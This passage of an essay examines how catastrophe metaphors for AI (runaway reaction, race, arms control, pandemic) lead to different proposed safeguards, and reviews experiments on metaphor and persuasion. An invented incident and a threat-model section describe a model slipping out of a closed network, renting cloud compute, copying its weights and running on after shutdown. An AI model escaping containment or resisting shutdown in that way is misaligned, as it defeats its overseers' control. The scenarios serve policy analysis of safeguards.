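# How catastrophe metaphors shape proposed AI safeguards

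## What the metaphors are and how a metaphor leads to a policy

People who warn that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe usually explain the danger by comparing it with something familiar. Four comparisons recur. Some people describe AI development as a runaway reaction that feeds on itself, as in a reactor, or as an arms race between companies or countries. Others describe AI itself as a weapon that calls for arms control, or as a pandemic that spreads once it has escaped. Each comparison leads people to favour a particular safeguard, meaning a technical, legal or diplomatic measure to prevent or limit serious harm from AI. For example, someone who thinks of a reactor looks for a shutdown button, while someone who thinks of rival powers looks for a treaty. Engineers and lawmakers may then spend years on that safeguard, so it matters whether the comparison led them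 to one that can work.

The runaway metaphor is the oldest of the four. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines than people can would set off an "intelligence explosion". For the other three, people usually cite two short texts from the spring of 2023.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter of 22 March from a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000 of them, wrote that AI labs were "locked in an out-of-control race" to build ever more powerful digital minds. They called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium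 if the labs did not act quickly. Those conditions make sense for a race, where a runner who stops alone loses. However, the precedents they cited for a pause come from biology, among them human cloning and gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen more capable), and do not include a race that the competitors called off.

No pause followed. Six months later Max Tegmark, who had organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that tech executives had not halted their work because they were in a "race to the bottom". He was now using the race metaphor, which had been the reason for a pause, to explain why there was none. The institute has since asked for more than a pause. In September 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, and its March 2026 declaration again opens with companies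 racing to deploy AI.

The second text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, is a single sentence. In it, leading scientists and the heads of several AI companies declared that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such ...". The organisers deliberately left out any mechanism, responsible party or remedy because they wanted to open up discussion and let experts see how many others shared their worry. The remedies came in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (30 May 2023), where its director, Dan Hendrycks, used the two comparisons for different purposes. He said that the world had cooperated successfully to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI needed the same level of effort. He also said that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, so it was not too early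 to set up institutions for AI. Other people, not Hendrycks, suggested that AI spreads like a virus or that inspectors could count it like warheads.

Even as a slogan, a comparison can suggest how hard a problem is to solve. In the forum discussion *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics*, one participant objected to the ozone layer as an alternative comparison. Governments dealt with the ozone layer, so the participant argued that the comparison would make the AI problem seem trivially easy.

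### What crosses from source to target

A metaphor explains one thing, the target, in terms of a more familiar thing, the source. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026), a study of metaphors in AI policy, uses the linguists' term "entailments" for the consequences that carry over from the source to the target. If argument is war, for example, then people attack and defend positions, and somebody wins. A metaphor also draws attention to some parts of the target and away from others, as when Stone says that describing AI as a race emphasizes speed over safety and ethics.

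The psychologist Dedre Gentner worked out rules for what travels. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, takes the old comparison of the atom with the solar system. The hearer first pairs the objects, sun with nucleus and planet with electron. Attributes, which describe one object alone, drop out: nobody concludes that the nucleus is yellow. Relations between objects survive, but only some of them. People carry over the fact that the sun is more massive than the planet and leave behind the fact that it is hotter. Gentner explains the difference by a principle of systematicity. Hearers prefer relations that belong to a connected system, and mass belongs to one that also includes force, distance and orbit, so that a change in one alters the others. Temperature plays no part in it. In Gentner's notation, a whole causal statement moves across at once:

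CAUSE [ATTRACTS (sun, planet), REVOLVES AROUND (planet, sun)]
→ CAUSE [ATTRACTS (nucleus, electron), REVOLVES AROUND (electron, nucleus)]

Systematicity suggests why remedies carry over so easily from one domain to another, although Gentner was not writing about policy. In a reactor, each fission releases neutrons that cause more fissions, and control rods stop the growth by absorbing neutrons. The rods are as much a part of this causal system as the neutrons are. Someone who maps fission onto AI research, with each improved model speeding up work on the next, therefore needs an AI counterpart to the rods to complete the comparison. A kill switch, meaning a standing ability to throttle, suspend or shut down an AI system on command, fits that role.

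A neat analogy doesn't guarantee that the switch exists or would work. *Analogy*, Gentner's (2025) survey of the field, calls such completions candidate inferences. The reasoner still has to check that the mapping is consistent, that the inference contradicts nothing already known about the target and, where there is a goal, that the inference bears on it. The ease with which a comparison comes to mind is also weak evidence that its causal parts match. In one experiment described in the survey, people had to find a persuasive analogy for a scenario that ran parallel to a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70 per cent used the film, compared with 30 per cent when the surface resemblance was low. Gentner notes, however, that surface and structural similarity often go together in ordinary life, and experts are better than novices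 at finding structural matches.

### From a picture to a remedy

Donald Schön of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a similar political argument in a 1979 essay, *Generative metaphor*. He held that the hard part of social policy is deciding what the problem is, rather than solving it, and that people do this through metaphors they seldom notice. *Generative metaphor and policy-making*, an encyclopedia entry from the Union of International Associations, retells his main example. Planners who see a slum as a blight want to cut it out, as a surgeon would, while those who see it as a natural community want to strengthen the life already there. For Schön, a generative metaphor makes both the problem and its solution seem obvious.

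Schön went further and argued that facts cannot settle such a conflict, because each side's metaphor already determines which facts that side considers relevant. This seems too strong, since planners can find out whether the residents of a cleared slum live longer or earn more afterwards. Schön could fairly reply that the two sides also disagree about what counts as an improvement.

*Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992) studies how policymakers reason this way about foreign policy. It describes a meeting on 21 July 1965 at which President Johnson and his advisers discussed whether to send 100,000 American troops to South Vietnam. George Ball argued against it. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to Saigon, replied by asking whether the others could not see the similarity to "our own indolence at Munich", where Britain and France had given way to Hitler in 1938. Khong writes the inference as a proportion,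 AX:BX::AY:BY. Munich (A) was a case of appeasement through indolence (X) and ended in world war (Y). Vietnam (B) shares X, so it will also end in Y. The inference is sound only if X caused Y at Munich and would do so again in Vietnam, and Lodge's remark gave no argument for either claim.

Khong says policymakers use analogies for six tasks: defining the situation, judging what is at stake, finding a prescription, and rating the options by their chances of success, their morality and their dangers. Sceptics answer that leaders choose a policy first and look for a respectable precedent afterwards. Khong, who interviewed Ball, McGeorge Bundy, Dean Rusk and other officials of the period, thinks the analogies influenced the decisions. The sceptics' suspicion is reasonable for AI too, since a company that wants lighter rules has a motive to talk about a race whether or not it thinks in those terms.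 Analogies do not always mislead. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy worried about repeating the mistakes of 1914 and about committing a Pearl Harbor in reverse. These worries helped turn him from an air strike to a naval blockade, which worked. Khong regards the case as an exception.

Together, these accounts describe how a metaphor leads to a policy. A speaker picks out the features of the target that match the source, then uses the source's causal story to explain the target. The story also assigns roles, including who must act. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) cites earlier research in which historical analogies assign social roles, define the moral stakes and prescribe a response. The remedy comes last and completes the pattern. Experiments on whether this process changes hearers' minds have given mixed results.

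The influence does not stop with the hearers of one speech. In 2023 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas reviewed the literature in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* and found metaphors at work in five stages of a society's response to a technology:

- **Invention.** The phrase "computer on wheels" reportedly helped keep engineers and investors interested in electric cars after General Motors cancelled its own.
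- **Study of the effects.** An analogy between software code and legal text drew lawyers into research on what code does to people.
- **The political agenda.** Campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines gained support by dwelling on the injuries, an approach that worked less well against "killer robots".
- **Policymaking.** Officials who class AI as a product reach for product-safety rules, which may miss risks that arise during development.
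- **Legislation and the courts.** Artists suing the makers of image generators call the software a collage tool. Some defenders prefer to compare it with an art inspector who takes measurements, which would make the training lawful.

Maas also lists 55 analogies for AI and the policy concerns that each raises. The nuclear weapon appears under "critical strategic asset", and it directs attention to geopolitics, races between states and proliferation. The list has no entry for pandemics, runaway reactions or the race itself. Maas doesn't claim that the list is complete, but the race's absence is understandable because most entries describe what AI is or does, whereas "race" describes the people who build it. The four catastrophe metaphors have different targets, so all four could be apt at once. The runaway is about a process of improvement, the race about the conduct of developers, arms control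 about relations between the holders of a capability, and the pandemic about copies and where they go.

### One incident, four descriptions

An invented incident shows how much the choice of metaphor affects which safeguards people propose. A company is training a new model inside a closed network. It has postponed an audit of that network because a rival is about to release a product. On a Friday evening, a faulty setting leaves a route to the internet open. While working on a long programming task, the model finds the route, downloads software, opens an account with a cloud provider and moves part of its work to a rented machine there. An engineer notices after eleven hours and closes the route, but nobody is sure what is still running on the rented machine.

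An observer who compares the incident to a reactor accident focuses on the eleven hours. Access led to software, software to an account, and the account to more computing power. Each step made the next one easier, while the people on duty saw nothing. In this view, the cause is a process that moved too fast for its operators, so responsibility lies with the company's control room, and the remedy is an automatic cut-off that does not wait for an engineer.

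If the story is told as a race, it begins earlier, with the audit, and the open route is only a symptom of commercial pressure. A better cut-off would leave that pressure in place, and another firm would soon skip another check. No company can solve this alone, because one that slows down gives its rival the lead, so the developers must agree to pause together or a government must bind them all. But races have winners, and someone else could take the same story as a reason to go faster and finish before a less careful competitor. The metaphor is compatible with both policies, and a person's choice between them depends on what they believe the winner could do with the prize.

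Diplomats would care more about what Friday night revealed than about the event itself. The company has a model that can get out of a closed network. Foreign governments now suspect this, but they cannot tell how many such models exist or what limits apply to them. Responsibility falls to states, which turn to arms control (agreements between rivals to limit, ban or inspect dangerous capabilities) and verification (the methods each party uses to check that the others are keeping the agreement).

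An epidemiologist would focus on the rented machine, which has hardly come up so far. They would ask whether the model copied its weights there (the numbers that make up a trained model, from which any holder can run more copies) and what other machines it has contacted. The company would be only the first patient, with little left to do except hand over its records. Cloud providers, network operators and some public agency would have to trace the contacts and isolate them. Their remedy would be containment, which means keeping an AI system, its copies or its weights inside a bounded environment, together with monitoring to catch the next case sooner.

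All four observers can accept every fact in the story. Their remedies are partly compatible but sometimes conflict. Outbreak responders would want the company to publish immediately exactly how the model got out, so that everyone else can look for the same signs. Someone focused on non-proliferation, which means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to new holders, would want that method kept secret.

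*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that although policymakers often reason successfully by analogy, faulty metaphors for AI have produced policies that operate in isolation and create irreconcilable incentives. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, a survey of recent research, includes an example from a headline. It quotes Jack Stilgoe's response to a report that the head of the AI company Anthropic had warned of a "dangerous path" without guardrails. Stilgoe asked whether, if the path is dangerous, we should take a different one.

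### Slogans, research and a test for borrowed safeguards

Some people use a comparison to get attention, and others use it to find something out. Maas notes that, strictly, a metaphor is an implied comparison between unlike things, while an analogy has some power to predict or explain, but then treats the two words as nearly interchangeable because people seem to process both in similar ways. A more useful distinction is what a speaker does when the comparison breaks down. The 2023 statement was a slogan, which was fair for its purpose. Its signatories needed only the claim that AI belongs among the gravest risks, so they would not have withdrawn it over any difference between a model and a warhead. A researcher picks a particular case, says which mechanism is supposed to carry over, and looks for where it does not. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, counts the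 discovery that a nuclear policy would fail for AI as a valuable lesson in its own right. The risk is that people take a remedy from a slogan and treat it as though research had established it. There is little research so far that could help prevent this, and Making Science Public found no academic study of metaphor devoted to the language of AI safety.

Researchers who want to discuss the danger directly write a threat model, a step-by-step account of how harm would come about, covering who or what causes it, by what route, how fast and under what conditions. The invented incident fits several threat models. In one, training has left the model with aims its developers did not intend (misalignment). It copies its weights to the rented machine, earns money online to pay the bills and keeps operating after the company shuts down the original. In another, the model has no such aims, but a criminal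 finds the copied weights and uses them. Both cases begin with the same events, and once the copy exists, an off switch in the company's own data centre would not stop it in either case, but the police would be looking for very different things.

A threat model makes it possible to test a borrowed safeguard. The test is to list what the safeguard depends on in its original field, then check whether each item holds for AI systems as they are, or as the threat model assumes them to be.

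| Safeguard in its original field | What it depends on there | What to check for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency shutdown of a reactor | Instruments register the rise in time; the reaction sits in one vessel; the fuel does not resist the rods | Whether operators notice in time, can reach every running copy and can count on the system not to work against the switch |
| Joint halt by rivals | The rivals know who is competing; each can see whether the others have stopped; each prefers a joint halt to a chance of winning | Whether developers can observe one another's training, and whether they want a halt at all |
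| Arms inspections | Inspectors can find and count the objects; the objects need scarce materials or large sites; governments control the holders | Whether anything in AI development is as countable as a warhead, and who holds it |
| Quarantine | Doctors recognise a case; they know how the disease passes on; isolation outlasts the infectious period | Whether anyone can recognise a stray copy and block its routes, given that software does not recover |

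The list has to come from the actual history of the source, not from popular memory of it. Lodge remembered Munich as a story about indolence. Others remember nuclear diplomacy as a success and forget that early plans for international control failed.

If a condition is missing, the safeguard will not work as borrowed, though engineers may be able to build a substitute or an agreement may create one. If all the listed conditions match, that is encouraging but doesn't prove the safeguard will work, because the list may have left out something so ordinary in the original field that nobody wrote it down. For example, reactor engineers have never needed to specify that uranium must be unaware of the control rods.

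Maas suggests asking, among other things, which features a metaphor makes prominent, which it obscures and which coalitions it helps to form. Those questions are useful, but Maas also holds that metaphors are only more or less suitable for a purpose and cannot really be wrong, whereas a safeguard can fail the people who rely on it. The test can therefore help somewhat even in the kind of dispute that Schön thought facts could not settle. People who will never agree on whether AI is more like a reactor or a rival power can still find out together whether a company can locate every copy of a model it has trained.

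## Whether metaphors change what people support

If a metaphor suggests a particular remedy, two groups who read the same facts described with different metaphors should support different remedies. Psychologists have seldom tested this prediction on AI, but they have tested it many times on other subjects, most famously crime.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) first asked 28 people to imagine a real wild beast or a real virus in a city and say what the city should do about it. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it, while everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and slow its spread. They then gave 485 students a short report on crime in an invented city called Addison. The crime figures were the same for everyone, but half the students read that crime was a wild beast preying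 on the city and lurking in every neighbourhood, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighbourhood. The students wrote, in their own words, what Addison should do.

Among those who read about a beast, 74 per cent mainly proposed enforcement, such as more police, harsher penalties or new jails, compared with 56 per cent of those who read about a virus. The rest of the virus group preferred to look for root causes or to improve schools and the economy. Hardly anyone noticed the metaphor's influence. When the researchers asked which part of the report had mattered most, only 15 students pointed to the metaphor, and most of the others underlined the statistics.

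In further experiments, a single word in the opening sentence ("Crime is a beast" or "Crime is a virus") was enough to produce a gap of 71 to 54 per cent. The word had to describe crime to have this effect. When people only supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without the metaphor, the two groups answered almost identically. When the metaphor was in the first sentence, 40 per cent of beast readers and 22 per cent of virus readers chose to look into the police or prisons before advising the city, but this difference disappeared when the same sentence came at the end. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that readers use a metaphor to interpret whatever comes after it, which fits Gentner's view that people carry over connected relations rather than loose associations.

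People who write their own answers may give the first remedy they think of, so Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, gave 939 people a list of four or five programmes and asked which was best. The gap was smaller but remained. An enforcement programme was the choice of 42 per cent of those who read that crime was a beast and 31 per cent of those who read that it was a virus. About half of those later asked to recall the metaphor could not, yet they had chosen a programme that fit it as often as those who could. In the combined data, the metaphor influenced Democrats and Independents but not Republicans, perhaps because Republicans already had firm views on crime.

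### A failed replication and a reply

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added a group that these experiments lacked, which read a report without a metaphor for crime. It began "Crime is a problem". They also suspected that the rest of the report was strengthening the metaphor's effect, since phrases such as "defense systems have weakened" suit both an animal attack and an illness, so they gave half of their readers a version without such phrases. They ran four experiments, one with 253 Dutch participants and three with 259, 252 and 1,026 Americans, and found no effect of the metaphor in any of them. The supporting phrases made no difference either.

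The first three experiments had little more than a one-in-four chance of detecting a small effect, but the fourth was large enough to detect one. In the fourth, 53 per cent of people who read the beast version, 55 per cent of those who read the virus version and 56 per cent of those who read the plain version put an enforcement measure first.

Steen and colleagues found that people moved towards enforcement after reading any version of the crime report, and attributed this to simply reading about crime. But some people may have changed their answers because the question changed. Before the report, the researchers asked about crime in the country's ten largest cities, and afterwards they asked about a single city where crime was rising fast.

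The reply depended on how one item in the list, neighbourhood watches and community outreach, was classified. In 2011 a panel of raters had placed it at 59 on a 100-point scale, slightly on the enforcement side. By 2014 a new panel had placed it at 37, on the side of social reform. In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) reclassified the item and combined a new experiment with part of the fourth one by Steen and colleagues. Under the new classification, 34.0 per cent of beast readers chose enforcement, compared with 29.6 per cent of virus readers. Under the old one, virus readers appeared keener on enforcement.

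There was a good reason to reclassify the item, but the effect is fragile because its direction depends on how one ambiguous answer is classified. The 4.4-point difference is also statistically significant only in a model that adjusts for factors such as age, sex and party. Without those adjustments, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

Their other new experiment is more convincing because it dropped the disputed item. In it, 521 people chose between street patrols and education reform. Patrols were chosen by 61.0 per cent of those who read the beast metaphor and 53.4 per cent of those who read the virus metaphor, a difference that only just passes the usual test of significance. The gap between the parties was almost three times as large, with 70.7 per cent of Republicans and 48.8 per cent of Democrats choosing patrols, but in 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky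 had written that a single metaphor could change opinion by more than the existing difference between the parties.

| Experiment | How people answered | People counted | Beast: enforcement first | Virus: enforcement first | Plain wording: enforcement first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, several metaphorical phrases | In their own words | 455 | 74% | 56% | No such group |
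| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, one word | In their own words | 246 | 71% | 54% | No such group |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013 | Four or five options | 939 | 42% | 31% | No such group |
| Steen and colleagues, 2014, fourth experiment | Five options | 1,026 | 53% | 55% | 56% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, combined data, item reclassified | Five options | 876 | 34% | 30% | Left out |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, disputed item dropped | Two options | 521 | 61% | 53% | No such group |

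These experiments show only that using one metaphor instead of a rival can sometimes shift people's choice of remedy by several percentage points. They do not show that either metaphor moves people away from what they would have chosen after a plain description. That comparison is more useful for AI, because a campaigner who is deciding whether to call AI development a race could also just describe what the companies are doing.

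People who advise on AI messaging still repeat the stronger version of the story. In *International AI Narratives Research*, a talk on how different groups speak about AI, Stone (2024) illustrates the crime experiment with phrases such as "prowling for victims" and "vaccinate our youth". The paragraph the students read in 2011 contained no phrases this elaborate. Stone also says that well-chosen metaphors, combined with an appeal to values and a coherent story, bring double-digit improvements in public understanding. Stone supports this with experience from focus groups and opinion surveys in Australian politics, where the effect of the metaphor is hard to separate from that of the rest of the message.

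### How small the average effect is

Any one experiment can mislead, so researchers also pool the results of many. Sopory and Dillard (2002) combined studies from 1983 to 2000 that compared metaphorical messages with literal ones. It found an average correlation between metaphor and persuasion of r = .07, on a scale where 0 means the metaphor made no difference and 1 means it fully determined people's answers. Van Stee (2018) found r = .09.

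Squaring r gives the share of the variation in people's answers associated with the wording, which is about 0.5 per cent for r = .07 and about 0.8 per cent for r = .09. Everything else about the people, including their politics and experience, accounts for the rest. The effect looks larger when expressed as votes. If a proposal divides people evenly overall, r = .07 corresponds to 53.5 per cent support among those who read the metaphor and 46.5 per cent among those who read the literal version. That gap could decide a close referendum, but participants in these experiments usually answer within minutes of reading one message, whereas voters hear from both sides for months.

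The crime experiments are consistent with this. Expressed as a correlation, the difference between the beast and virus metaphors is about .18 in the first experiment of 2011, .12 in the 2013 experiments and .09 in the two-option experiment of 2015. Part of the decline may come from the change of task, because people can overlook a remedy more easily than they can reject one that is listed. The lower figures are probably the better guide for policy, since officials and voters mostly choose among proposals that others have written.

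Results also depend on what counts as a metaphor. Across 91 experiments on political topics from 2000 to 2017, with almost 35,000 participants, metaphorical messages influenced people more than non-metaphorical ones by an average of d = 0.11, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. The difference was 0.04 when researchers had changed only some of the words, for example by describing a policy dispute as a battle. It was 0.22 when the whole message followed a metaphorical idea, as when a news report treats an election as a game by dwelling on who is ahead, with or without sporting terms. If one reader is picked at random from each group, the reader of the metaphor will lean further in its direction about 51 times in 100 when d is 0.04 and about 56 times when it is 0.22. Effects were larger on people's beliefs (0.29) than on their attitudes (0.10),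 and there was no reliable effect on what they intended to do.

The larger figure reflects differences in information as well as metaphor. A report about who is winning an election, for example, leaves out what the candidates propose. People who warn about AI also combine metaphor with information. Someone who describes AI research as a runaway reaction usually goes on to explain how each model could speed up work on the next. If listeners then support a kill switch, the explanation may have persuaded them, and they might have reacted the same way without the metaphor.

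One experiment outside AI did use the word "race". In *Metaphors for the War (or Race) against Climate Change*, Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017) described the effort to reduce emissions as either a war or a race. People who read about a war saw the problem as more urgent and were more willing to change their own behaviour than people who read about a race. It would be risky to apply this result to AI, because the metaphor works differently there. Climate change is a shared danger, and acting faster makes everyone safer, whereas an AI race is between rivals, and many of the people who use the metaphor think the speed itself is the danger.

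### Experiments about AI

Zhang and Dafoe (2019) ran the survey experiment closest to the arms-race metaphor, reported in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. They told all respondents that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short articles. The first urged the United States to stay ahead, the second warned that an arms race could end in a catastrophic war, and the third appealed to the common interests of humanity. Everyone then rated two policies: investing more in military AI and cooperating with China to avoid the dangers of a race.

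Only the article about the dangers changed opinions. Its readers agreed more with cooperation than with investment, while the other groups rated the two about equally. Every respondent had already encountered the phrase "arms race", so the study cannot isolate the phrase's effect. It does suggest that people who accept that there is a race can still be open to either policy, and that stating a consequence can lead them to favour one.

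Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested a message closer to the runaway metaphor in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. In March 2020 they divided 1,936 American adults into four groups. One read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Another read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", which communication researchers call the Pandora's box or "runaway science" frame. A third read both messages, and the fourth read neither. All four groups then said whether they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it altogether, and the researchers averaged the answers into a score from 0 to 4.

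The hopeful group averaged 2.59 and the fearful group 2.41, a small but significant difference (d = 0.17). Neither differed significantly from the group that read neither message, which averaged 2.50. Pictures made no difference on their own but interacted with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, when the fearful sentence came with images of murderous film robots. That sentence stated plainly that AI is dangerous and, despite the name of the frame, mentioned no box, monster or runaway process. The study is therefore better evidence about frightening claims than about metaphors. The survey also included no questions about safeguards short of a complete ban.

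The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the largest test of metaphors for AI, surveyed 7,867 American adults in three waves to find better ways of explaining bias. Some of the messages tested said that AI "echoes" or "amplifies" society's prejudices. When the echo message also mentioned powerful interests, agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 6.5 per cent higher than in a control group. Without that mention, it was less than 2 per cent higher. However, the control group read nothing, and the echo message also explained in ordinary language how bias gets into AI. The researchers also asked about policies, including new legal duties for AI companies, but the institute's graphs cover only how well people understood the issue.

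Other researchers have varied what people are told about AI without comparing it to a reactor, a race or a disease. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found in an experiment with 2,142 Americans that good news about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulating it. Hou and colleagues (2026) studied anthropomorphic language, which describes AI as if it were a person, with 815 participants. *AI risk communication for public mobilization* tested message themes with 1,063 respondents. Risks to jobs and to children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and existential risk ranked last in every demographic group. All four catastrophe metaphors are about existential risk, so even a good one may move people less than a message about their children's safety.

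None of these experiments directly tests whether catastrophe metaphors change which AI safeguards people support. To test that, researchers would present the same facts about AI to several groups, using the metaphor of a runaway reaction for one group, a race or a pandemic for others, and plain words for another. They would then ask everyone about kill switches, treaties and containment. The dispute over neighbourhood watches suggests that researchers should first find out which safeguard people associate with which metaphor, because the answer is not always obvious. A pause in training, for example, could be a remedy for a race or for a runaway process. They would also need a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of r = .09 between two wordings, a study needs nearly 1,000 people for that comparison alone. If the true effect is as small as the d = 0.04 found for changes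 of wording, it needs almost 20,000.

### Polls on safety and beating China

When pollsters ask Americans to choose between regulating AI and staying ahead of China, most choose regulation. In February 2026, the polling firm Change Research surveyed 1,741 registered voters. According to the firm's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, voters consistently chose regulation even if the country might lose its lead. These polls measure opinion after years in which politicians have talked about an AI race with China, but they cannot show how the metaphor affected anyone's views.

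The answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. Change Research asked people to weigh one aim against the other. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, and only 22 per cent called it not too important or not at all important. The two results are compatible, because someone can want the country to lead and still prefer rules when the two conflict. Similarly, many of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents agreed both with investing in military AI and with cooperating with China. A campaigner who quotes only one poll can make the public look either eager for the race or indifferent to it.

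Who funded a poll also matters when interpreting its results. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported on a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members fear for their work. The poll found more support for guardrails and copyright protection than for the belief that America must lead China in technology. It compared the popularity of separate statements, which is a weaker test than making respondents choose between them.

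The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that works on AI regulation, polled 1,007 likely voters from opt-in web panels in June 2026 and published the full wording of every question in its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). The institute's summary, *The AI Safety Majority*, reports that just 16 per cent would bar states from regulating AI and that voters want advanced AI to be "stoppable" however the question is framed. An interested sponsor doesn't make a result false, but sponsors choose which questions to ask, and the agreement between these polls would be stronger evidence if their sponsors had wanted different answers.

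These majorities suggest that talk of a race is not enough to turn people against regulation, though no poll can rule out that support for rules would have been even higher without it. Frightening metaphors may also have little effect because most voters already worry about AI. In the Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence*, 36 per cent of American voters surveyed called AI a big threat and another 35 per cent found it concerning.

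### Why officials may react differently

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were students or members of the public. The officials who decide whether to build a safeguard differ from them in several ways, some of which could make officials more susceptible to metaphors and others less.

Many officials already have a position on AI. If Republicans ignored the crime metaphors because they had made up their minds about crime, then a senator who has spent two years on AI bills should be hard to sway with a single word. Officials also have advisers and opponents who can point out the weaknesses of a comparison, as George Ball could in the debate over Vietnam. But many local policymakers surveyed in the United States in 2022 and 2023 felt underprepared and poorly informed about AI. An official who knows little about the technology but must make decisions about it has more use for a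 familiar comparison than a survey respondent does.

Officials also hear the same metaphor repeatedly. Stone's talk draws on 300,000 words by politicians, civil servants, companies, campaigners and members of the public in the EU, the UK and the US, much of it from committee hearings. Industry speakers consistently used the metaphor of a race, while campaigners and the public mixed many metaphors. Stone thinks this consistency gives industry an advantage with legislators. That is plausible, but counting who says what cannot show that anyone was persuaded. Nor can the effect of years of repetition be inferred from experiments with one short text.

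Officials may also choose a metaphor only after they have made a decision. Khong answers sceptics who suspected the same of historical analogies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz using the race with China as an argument against European-style rules. Such a remark may not persuade the public. *UK Compass*, a study of British opinion on AI, warns that persuasion that starts from policymakers' metaphors never reaches the metaphors the public uses. The only framing it tested that appealed to supporters of both the Greens and Reform UK presented regulation as a way to limit billionaires' power over technology.

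Finally, a small average effect has different consequences in a small group. A shift of seven percentage points amounts to hundreds of thousands of people among millions of voters, but only one or two members of a committee of twenty. Those one or two votes may change nothing or may decide whether a bill goes forward.

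## Runaway reactions and AI that improves AI

The runaway reaction is the only one of the four catastrophe metaphors that researchers have expressed mathematically. Physicists can state exactly when a chain reaction grows and when it dies out, and economists have worked out a similar condition for AI systems that help build better AI systems. Researchers can therefore check how well the metaphor fits the data, some of which are very recent.

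### From Turing's pile to an intelligence explosion

The comparison goes back to Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing was answering the objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to. He compared an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile, an early name for a nuclear reactor. The neutron causes a disturbance that dies away if the pile is below the critical size, but in a larger pile it may grow until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds were "sub-critical", because an idea produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few were "super-critical" and might turn the idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be super-critical too, but his question was about originality, not self-improvement.

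I. J. Good, who had worked under Turing as a wartime codebreaker, added that step with his idea of an intelligence explosion. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every such activity could design better machines, and the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Good treated control as a separate question from speed. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that people quote less often.

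Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) uses the reactor analogy again to make Good's claim more precise. Physicists describe a chain reaction by its neutron multiplication factor, k, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. The AI counterpart of k is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Stated this way, Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow could turn out to be false.

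### Why a reactor gives its operators time

If k is 0.99, a thousand neutrons lead to 990 in the next generation, then 980, and the reaction dies out. If k is exactly 1, the reaction is steady, which is how a power station runs. If k is above 1, the reaction grows, and how fast depends on how long a generation lasts.

In a typical water-cooled reactor, a generation lasts about a ten-thousandth of a second. If every neutron appeared at the moment of fission, a k of just 1.001 would multiply the power by about 22,000 in one second, too fast for any operator to react. However, about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons from uranium-235 come from fragments that decay later, typically after several seconds. While k stays below roughly 1.0065, the reaction cannot grow without these delayed neutrons, so it grows much more slowly. At a k of 1.001, the power takes more than half a minute to double, which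 gives operators time to notice the rise and insert the control rods. Above 1.0065, the reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons, too fast for operators to respond.

AI development also has a delay, because a better model speeds up research only after a company has trained it, tested it and put it to work. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) builds this delay into a modern version of k, the "recursive reproduction number". This number is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress becomes harder. When it is above 1, a small gain grows from one development cycle to the next. If it is 1.5 and the delay is six months, the gain cannot double faster than about every ten months, however much computing power the company adds. AI companies have every reason to shorten this delay, whereas a neutron's delay is fixed by physics.

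### The formula for AI software

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses a simple model of the feedback. Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much developers can get out of a given amount of compute, and let C be all the research effort so far. Suppose that

S = C^r

where the feedback exponent r is the number of times S doubles for each doubling of C. Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that better software means proportionally more effort:

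dC/dt ∝ S

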